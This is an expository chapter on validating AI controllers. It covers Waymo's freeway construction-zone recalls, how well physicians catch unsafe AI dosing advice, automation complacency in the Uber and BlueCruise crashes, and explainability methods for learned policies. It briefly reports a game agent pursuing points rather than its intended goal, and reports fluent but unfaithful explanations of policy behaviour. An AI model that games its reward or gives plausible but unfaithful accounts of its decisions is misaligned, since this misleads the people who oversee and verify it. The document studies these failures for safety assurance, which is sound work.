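In November 2025, Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that the company had validated its freeway driving on closed courses and in simulation, and that employees and their guests had been taking freeway trips for more than a year. The preparation included thousands of synthetic scenarios, some as unusual as cars flipping over. Construction was also a known hazard. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi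 company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

The cars nevertheless drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists them:

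- April 11, Phoenix: one car drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction.
- April 19, Phoenix: five cars did the same.
- May 18, San Francisco Bay Area: seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

In the report, Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation is more interesting for validation, because testing each hazard separately in a simulator would not reveal a bad choice between two of them. The company suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on June 25.

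Waymo's cars had more closed-lane incidents in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing a later recall filing, counts eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy on November 20 and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions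 or injuries.

### How a good average can hide a specific hazard

These events don't contradict the injury record, because almost nothing about them could have appeared in it. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives at speed past road workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate. The Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in NHTSA's crash data, though Waymo's recall report lists six cases of cars entering freeway construction zones there.

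Even if all 13 entries had hurt someone, adding them to Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have lowered the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 81%. If all 13 had caused serious injuries, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to about 72%, and Waymo would still have compared well with human drivers. An average over hundreds of millions of miles gives very little weight to a situation that occupies a tiny fraction of them, however dangerous it is.

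Risk can also move from one group of people to another while the total falls. Fewer crashes at intersections benefit drivers, passengers and pedestrians in the city, but the danger in a closed freeway lane falls mainly on the construction crew, who gain little from safer intersections while they are at work. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related criticism in Infobae's report. He says aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases.

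The average is still the right figure for some decisions. A city that wants to know whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries on its streets should give the 82% a lot of weight, and should not reject the service because of a freeway problem that has injured nobody. Waymo also doesn't present the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough. It says it has to show this in its safety case before each release, and that it uses the crash record afterwards to check the process.

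That check is slow to find such hazards, and construction zones aren't the only example. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. In both cases, the company learned of the hazard from individual events while the average stayed excellent.

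Shared software makes such hazards worse because every car that runs it can repeat the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but seven of Waymo's cars, which all run the same software, made the same kind of mistake on May 18. The 13 entries are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 13, and statistics that treat each car's failure as independent will understate the uncertainty.

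This risk should also be measured by how often cars enter the closed lanes they encounter, not by miles driven. Waymo's recall report gives the number of entries but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so that rate can't be estimated from it. California will lift its ban only after Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. By the rule of three, 300 closures without an entry would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars enter fewer than 1% of them. They would have to be different closures, with different layouts of signs and cones, because 300 cars passing the same one would mostly repeat a single test.

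## Validation with people in the loop

When testing can't rule out a dangerous mistake, developers often give a person the job of catching it. For example, a doctor confirms each dose, or a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car. An assurance case that relies on this person needs evidence that they will catch the mistake, just as it needs evidence for its claims about the policy.

### Three jobs called "human in the loop"

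The phrase "human in the loop" refers to three jobs, and evidence that people do one of them well doesn't show that they do the others well.

Some people judge a design before anyone uses it, such as test pilots and the clinical experts who defined hazardous scenarios for the AI Clinician. A reader of the assurance case needs to know what these judges saw, whether they work independently of the developers, and how often they find deliberately planted faults. Expertise alone isn't enough. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with formal methods only somewhat helped people judge specifications.

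Some people share each decision with the controller, such as a doctor who accepts or rejects a recommended dose, or the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Validation should measure how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, using the real interface and a realistic workload.

A supervisor lets the machine act and intervenes when it goes wrong. The evidence has to show that supervisors notice a rare failure after hours without incident and have time to correct it.

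One person can do two of these jobs. For example, the safety pilots aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown under the control of learned software, could both assess the software and take over from it. EASA's levels of AI describe how people and software divide the work, but not how well the people do their part.

Asking people what they think of a design can inform the design, but it doesn't show how they will behave when using it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians and showed mock alerts to 11 of them. Of the 57, 75% would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. Ten of the 11 preferred alerts that change nothing unless the clinician opts in. Designers should take these answers seriously, but they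 are stated views about hypothetical cases. Although 79% of the clinicians agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, the study did not measure whether they would over-rely on it themselves.

### A simulated intensive-care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how physicians respond to bad advice from an AI. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians walked through a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen showing AI advice. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

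Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The screen then showed the AI's recommendation, and the physician chose again. The physician also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, and whether they would stop the recommended doses if they were about to be given automatically. The advice was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two. Across all physicians there were 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

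The researchers invented all the advice instead of using a real AI, and they defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose. They told the physicians that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 83% (95% interval 75–91%) | 29% (21–37%) |
| Physician would stop it or asked for senior help | 92% (86–98%) | not reported |
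| Physician asked for senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who would have let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion. They assume the senior would most likely have rejected it, which is plausible for extreme doses, but no senior was present to test this. Physicians had also asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so some of these requests had nothing to do with the AI. Under the same rule, physicians would have stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of safe advice.

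Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). A hospital that relies on the 92% figure therefore has to show that a senior physician is available whenever a junior one uses the system, including at night.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. That is 5% of the 38 cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

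A recommendation can affect what a physician prescribes even if they stop it. Physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of all trials after seeing the advice. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. This is probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what the physicians had in mind, since both kinds of advice had a similar influence relative to that distance. Still, a physician can refuse an overdose and then prescribe more than they would have otherwise, which the 83% doesn't capture. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice did tend to ask for help, though.

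Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look significantly more at its explanations, and they didn't go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. Senior physicians made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with gaze data, so these results come mostly from junior physicians.

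### How far the 83% can be trusted

A simulated ward provides far better evidence than a questionnaire, but several features of this one probably made bad advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues concede that this could inflate the stopping rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and had only one patient. They knew the system was unproven, and after every recommendation a researcher asked whether they would stop it. A third of the advice was unsafe, so a physician who became suspicious early on had good reason to remain suspicious.

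The 83% is also an average over at most six kinds of mistake, because the researchers wrote safe and unsafe versions of only six patient cases. The interval of 75% to 91% is probably somewhat too narrow, since each physician contributed two of the 76 unsafe trials.

Some differences between the simulation and a real ward put the physicians at a disadvantage. In a hospital they could examine the patient, order more tests, and correct a poor dose an hour later when the blood pressure changed. Intensive-care doctors also normally set a blood pressure target and leave the exact dose to the nurse, so choosing the dose in the simulation was an unfamiliar task.

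As in the AI Clinician's hazard scenarios, the unsafe doses were extreme, and an independent panel of specialists checked them, so the label "unsafe" was more than a matter of opinion. Differences of opinion are a bigger concern for the 29% figure on safe advice. Given identical information, the physicians' own first choices varied widely, so many who stopped safe advice may just have disagreed with it, as they would with a colleague.

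### Residual risk after the physician's check

Suppose that a share u of a system's recommendations is unsafe, and that physicians stop a share s of the unsafe ones. The share of all recommendations that are unsafe and get through is

u × (1 − s).

With u = 1% and s = 83%, the share of recommendations that are unsafe and get through is 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.17%. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are unsafe, and physicians stop 83 of them and let 17 through. They also stop 29% of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 2,870. Stopping a safe recommendation is a loss only when it was better than what the physician did instead, but the system is worth installing only if its advice is sometimes better.

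In the simulation, about 59% of the recommendations that physicians stopped were unsafe. If only 1% of all recommendations were unsafe, that would fall to 83 out of roughly 2,950, or one in 36, so nearly all the stops would be unnecessary. A hospital manager who saw these numbers might well ask doctors to override the system less often.

The risk also adds up over a patient's stay. Three days of hourly recommendations make 72 decisions. If each has a 0.17% chance of being unsafe and going uncaught, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9983⁷², or about 11.5%. With one recommendation every four hours, as in the AI Clinician, it is about 3%. Whether an unsafe dose does harm depends on how soon someone corrects it.

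### When people and policy fail on the same cases

The calculation above takes the rate at which physicians stopped invented errors and applies it to the errors a real policy would make. It is correct only if physicians find the real errors as easy to spot as the invented ones.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging people and AI as a team. It takes a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%, and multiplies their miss rates to get a joint failure rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. This holds if the misses are independent. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the joint rate is 20%, the same as for the person alone. If they never miss the same hazard, it is zero. We can't determine where a real team falls in this range from the two accuracy figures alone.

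Sometimes there's good reason to expect a doctor and a learned policy to make different mistakes. A doctor who can see fluid losses that are missing from the record may easily catch the resulting bad advice. But a faulty pressure sensor misleads both. They can also fail together because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) points out that if an AI leaves out a finding, this bias makes the clinician unlikely to find it independently.

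If half of the unsafe recommendations were subtle, and physicians stopped these no more often than they stop safe advice (29% of the time), the overall stopping rate would fall from 83% to 56%, and the number of unsafe recommendations that get through would rise from 17 to 44 in 10,000.

### When errors are rare

People are also worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research in which observers watching for a rare signal did worse as the signal became rarer and as they watched for longer.

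Part of this can happen without any loss of skill. In signal detection theory, an observer acts when suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for safe and unsafe advice, stopping rates of 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice imply that the two means are 0.954 + 0.553 = 1.51 standard deviations apart. Suppose physicians tire of false alarms and raise their threshold until they stop only 5% of safe advice. They can still tell safe from unsafe advice as well as before, but they stop only about 45% of unsafe advice.

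| Assumption, with 1% of advice unsafe | Unsafe advice stopped | Unsafe advice that gets through, per 10,000 | Safe advice stopped, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior help always works | 92% | 8 | not reported |
| As in the simulation | 83% | 17 | 2,870 |
| Half of the errors are subtle | 56% | 44 | 2,870 |
| Physicians stop only 5% of safe advice | 45% | 55 | 495 |
| Both of the last two | 25% | 75 | 495 |
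| No physician | 0% | 100 | 0 |

The last three assumptions that involve a physician are illustrative and were not measured. They show that the same physicians with the same skills could remove most of the risk or only a quarter of it, depending on conditions the simulation didn't reproduce. Real vigilance could fall further, because a bored observer may also become worse at telling safe from unsafe.

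Testing at a realistic error rate takes many more sessions. For physicians to meet 76 unsafe recommendations at a rate of 1%, they would have to review 7,600 recommendations. At six per session, that takes about 1,270 sessions instead of 38. Airport security partly solves this problem with X-ray software that sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A hospital couldn't safely insert overdoses into advice for current patients, but it could mix them into a long series of past cases that doctors review for training.

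### Automation complacency

The problem is worse for a supervisor, who may have nothing to do for hours. Automation complacency is a drop in performance when people don't monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because it rarely fails. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recounts her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

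A more reliable machine can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) mentions that more automation improves routine performance but makes people much worse at noticing and handling failures. Choosing experienced staff and warning them of the danger may not help much. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction.

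### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

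- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected the woman. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. It then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and gave the operator no warning.
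- 0.2 seconds before impact, an alarm sounded and the car began a plan to slow down gradually.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator took hold of the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the operator to handle real emergencies. For the same reason, the software didn't brake hard if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

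The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once, during an earlier pass along the same road, for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about one second before the crash, whereas the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to brake in time to prevent it.

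The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it treated that distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and also blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. The operator had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and had received an award for her performance. She had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber also had evidence before the crash that some other operators weren't supervising their cars, because its infrequent checks of in-car video between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy.

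About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person's official task was to record unusual events, but they might have seen the woman or objected to the operator watching television. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and the factory braking system, removed the one-second delay, and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

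### Monitoring the supervisor

A gaze camera is a sensible remedy, but it also has to be tested. In February 2024, a Ford in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour and killed that car's driver. The Ford was steering itself in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode that requires the driver to watch the road at all times. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the Ford's driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances, and otherwise looked at the navigation screen. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout because every glance at the road reset its timer.

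The driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires cars with its top rating to detect drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds in 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A system built to that standard would probably have warned him. Just before the crash, a driver ahead of him who was steering manually changed lanes in time to miss the same stationary car.

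Eight days later in Philadelphia, another driver using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. Investigators think she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When they had a man hold a phone there in the same model of car, the camera consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and going about 27 miles per hour over the limit, so her crash is weaker evidence about complacency. We can't learn from these two crashes how often drivers stop paying attention. For that, the NTSB cites on-road studies in which people did more unrelated tasks and looked away for longer with partial automation on than when they drove manually.

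### Whether there is time to take over

Even an attentive supervisor can take over too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. This interval must be shorter than the time budget, which is the time the driver has to act in that situation.

Experiments usually give drivers ample warning before they must take over. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* lists earlier studies with 5 to 8 seconds of warning and itself uses 7. Real cars may give much less. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles in situations beyond what their steering systems could handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.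 Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to such a request. A driver who was watching the road might notice the drift earlier, but one who waited for the request would typically respond too late.

An experiment with a 7-second warning can't support a safety claim about a car that gives half a second of warning. An average takeover time can't support it either, because half of all drivers may be slower. *Highly automated driving* found that drivers' success in taking over depended most on their working memory, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Manufacturers can't select their customers for these traits the way they can select and train test drivers.

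### What a human safeguard can justify

The best argument for human oversight is that it works much of the time. Physicians in the simulation would have stopped most of the dangerous doses, and even in the worst illustration above, the physician removes a quarter of the unsafe advice. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. People also notice things that a policy has no input for, and can recognise that a requirement is wrong even when the policy meets it perfectly. Removing people because they are imperfect would be a mistake unless something better replaces them.

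The case against relying on human operators is that their oversight tends to be weakest where a safety argument needs it most, on the rare failures of a machine that is usually right. Relying on them can also lead designers to remove other protection. Uber's engineers let the car wait a second before responding to an emergency because an operator was there to brake, a delay that would have been unacceptable without one.

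Adding more approval steps may not help, since people who approve hundreds of correct actions a day soon stop checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends placing people only where they can judge competently. The sepsis system, for example, could make small routine dose adjustments automatically and require a physician's decision only for large ones. The physician would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention. But this depends on a filter that reliably identifies risky cases, because any error it misses would reach the patient with no human check.

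A developer who wants credit for a human safeguard should therefore make a falsifiable claim about its performance, such as "Physicians with a full patient load stop at least 80% of vasopressor overdoses when 1% of recommendations are unsafe." "A clinician reviews every recommendation" only describes a procedure, and would be true even if the clinician approved everything. The simulation doesn't establish the 80% figure, but a hospital could test it before the system reaches a patient and keep measuring it afterwards.

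## What explanations of a policy contribute to assurance

In the simulated intensive-care ward, the screen showed explanations next to each recommended dose so that a physician could recognise bad advice by the bad reasons behind it. Engineers hope to use explanations in a similar way before deployment, to check whether a policy that passes its tests does so for the right reasons.

An explanation of a learned controller can be about:

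- one action: why did the delivery robot stop here?
- the whole policy: how does the robot decide when to cross a road?
- a failure: what led the robot to hit the kerb, and what would have prevented it?
- a safety mechanism: why did the shield, which blocks actions that a model shows to be unsafe, keep the robot from moving forward?

An accurate explanation of one action applies only to the situation in which the policy selected it, so it can't support a claim about a whole campus. An explanation of the shield can cover the whole campus, but it doesn't show why the policy selects one permitted action over another.

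In interpretability by design, the policy is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, so it needs no separate explanation. Post hoc explanation leaves the neural network in control and describes it afterwards, so the description can be wrong. But a tree isn't always readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the rules behind a large tree's action but can't do the tree's computation themselves.

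### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it satisfying. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. In an assurance case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because a reviewer who finds it satisfying may stop investigating.

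Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found that fluent explanations of a policy can still lead to wrong predictions of what it will do. They trained three policies for a survival game called Crafter and used language models to explain the policies' decisions in 41 scenarios. Another language model used each explanation to predict what the policy would do in five altered states, and the researchers ran the policy to check. Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct.

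Kim and colleagues' own method breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and querying the policy, and removes or rewrites any that fail. This raised the share of correct predictions to 46%, compared with 18% when the language model only reflected on its draft without querying the policy. The percentages depend on how hard the predictions are, so they are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them.

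Some newer driving models write a description of the scene and a reason for their manoeuvre before choosing a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the recorded reasoning, from mechanistic faithfulness, which can be assessed only by intervening on the intermediate steps. For example, if changing "the light is red" to "the light is green" in the written reasoning doesn't change what the car does, the sentence probably played no part in the decision.

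### Feature importance and counterfactuals

Feature importance assigns each input a score for how much it affected a decision. A simple method replaces one input at a time with a neutral value and records how much the policy's preference for its chosen action changes. Gradient methods score each input by the effect of a tiny change in it. SHAP averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. The scores can be presented as a ranking or, for a camera image, as a heat map. A heat map that highlights a pedestrian indicates that the pedestrian affected the decision, but doesn't show whether the policy would brake for one.

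A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the situation that would have changed the action. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, find the smallest such changes by searching outwards from the actual state:

1. Describe the state as a list of variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus one for each category that differs.
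2. Query the policy in every state one step away.
3. If the action stays the same in a state, query that state's neighbours too. If the action changes, record the state and go no further in that direction.
4. When no new states are left, the recorded states closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals. The states with an unchanged action form the robustness region.

In their taxi simulation, a trained policy picks up a passenger who is at the taxi's location. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changes the action, as it should, so a larger region isn't always better. In another state, where the taxi is driving towards a passenger, the region has 125 states. An untrained policy that tries to drive into a wall has a region of nine states.

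These counterfactuals are faithful because they come from querying the policy itself. But the search can reach states that could never occur in practice, and its results depend on which variables the engineer chose. If the variables are raw pixels, the smallest change might mean nothing to a person.

### Extracting and verifying a decision tree

To explain a whole policy, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER:

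1. Run the trained network and record its action in each state it visits.
2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the expected return if the network stays in control, and the second term is the expected return after the worst available action. A state where one bad action loses the game gets a large weight.
3. Draw a sample of states in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to it.
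4. Let the tree control the system, and label each state it visits with the action the network would have taken there. Add these states to the data and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The fourth step is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network seldom visits. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree matched a network well on recorded states, but when used to balance a pole on a cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right. The weights help keep the tree small. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for an older method without weights.

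Trees are also much easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a logic solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Adding one rule to the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle. After each fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

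The original network did not fail in the case the solver found, but Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it fails in others. Their proof covers the tree and not the network, so engineers get a verified controller only if they install the tree.

### A tree that agrees with the network on 99% of states

Suppose a delivery robot's network brakes for bollards, parked bicycles and most pedestrians, but drives on when a pedestrian steps out from the side. Engineers record 10,000 decisions, of which 100 involve such a pedestrian, and fit a decision tree with the rule "brake if anything is close ahead". The tree disagrees with the network on those 100 decisions but matches it on the other 9,900, so they agree 99% of the time.

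Suppose also that a mission has 100 decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of a pedestrian stepping out, and that driving on causes a collision half the time.

| | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Action when a pedestrian steps out | Drives on | Brakes |
| Chance of a collision each time | 50% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a collision per mission | 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39% | 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰ = 0.1% |

An analyst who verified the tree would report a collision rate of 0.1% for a robot whose actual rate is 39%. Ordinary testing would soon expose a rate that high. But if a pedestrian stepped out at only one decision in 100,000, the tree would agree with the network 99.999% of the time, and the robot would still hit someone in about one mission in 2,000.

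VIPER's weights only partly solve this problem. If a wrong action lowers the return by 100 points when a pedestrian steps out and by 1 point otherwise, the 100 rare states have a total weight of 10,000, against 9,900 for all the rest. They make up about half of the sample, so errors on them greatly reduce the tree's accuracy on it. But the weights come from the network's estimates of return. If the network drives on when a pedestrian steps out, its estimates probably don't account for a collision. They may be about the same for braking and driving on, in which case these states would get little weight. The weights therefore help a tree to copy the caution a network has learned, but can't reveal a danger that the network has failed to learn.

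*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) verifies decision trees distilled from the policy networks of simulated drone teams. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of states, and PRISM calculated that a team of five drones following the trees had a 0.3% chance of a collision per mission, below the limit of 1%. But the networks' collision probability could exceed the trees' by as much as the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. Over 200 steps, this gives an upper bound of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

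They therefore simulated the networks directly in 10,000 missions and found collisions in 0.2%. This is good evidence that the networks meet the limit in the simulator, but the trees did not contribute to it. Farooq and Iqbal also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. However, if drones are that close less than 7% of the time, the trees are less accurate there than elsewhere.

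### Combining explanation with model checking

Where the model is small enough, analysts can avoid the gap by querying the network itself, as Gross did for the blood bank. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses this approach to examine the internals of a network that drives a simulated taxi. The model checker Storm verified that the taxi always completes its first job before running out of fuel, and that it always completes its second job before running out. Twelve states were relevant to the first property and 206 to the second.

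Gross and Spieker then ran the network on each set of states and calculated the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons. They built a graph from these correlations and ranked the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. For completing two jobs, the top-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. When they cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the same as the chance of picking the right destination at random from the four possible ones. Cutting the connections from the top-ranked inputs for completing one job reduced the probability of completing one job to zero.

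This is a stronger test than a heat map offers, because it measures the effect on the whole task. But Gross and Spieker don't report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, and cutting almost any input might break the policy. Correlations over 12 states are also unreliable, since two unrelated neurons have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.58 in either direction.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shield instead of the network. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The answer comes in three levels:

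- A first tree sorts states by risk. This one is "critical", meaning that some actions are too risky and others are not, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- A second tree shows which actions the shield allows. Here the car may only brake, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
- A third tree shows what would follow from the blocked action. At its present speed the car would reach position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle even if it braked.

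In the largest highway example, the shield is a table of 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. The two-level version has a first-level tree of 57 nodes and second-level trees that average 45. For a model of Boeing's taxiing system, a table of 1,105 entries becomes a first-level tree of 21 nodes and second-level trees of about 6 nodes each.

The first-level tree classifies every state exactly as the risk calculation does, so it is never wrong about the shield, though it can be wrong about the road if the model is wrong. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work. Such a study is needed because participants in a study by Siu and colleagues judged specifications no better when they were presented as decision trees than as formulas.

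### Finding wrong rewards and spurious inputs

An assurance team could use explanations to discover that a policy pursues the wrong goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes game-playing policies built in readable stages. Each policy lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as distances, and passes these to a decision tree that picks the action. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child. The tree showed that the policy instead stayed at the bottom punching monkeys, which earned more points. An extra reward for approaching the child corrected this. Counting completed levels would also have revealed the problem, but not what the policy was responding to.

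People who haven't built the policy find this harder. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), users correctly identified an agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour 34.9% of the time on average, and 53% with the best method, and they were overconfident. Other studies are more encouraging. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations that covered how the agents in a team depended on one another helped users predict more accurately which tasks the team would complete.

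Explanations could also expose a spurious input, one that correlates with the right answer in training but has no real connection to it. Pong is again the best example. Networks trained to play it scored well, and heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems sensible. But the readable policy that Delfosse and colleagues trained relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the networks and the readable policy played no better than chance. Retraining the readable policy without the opponent as an input solved the problem.

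The heat maps did include the opponent's paddle, but nobody had a reason to find that suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this problem systematically on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, and compared several kinds of explanation.

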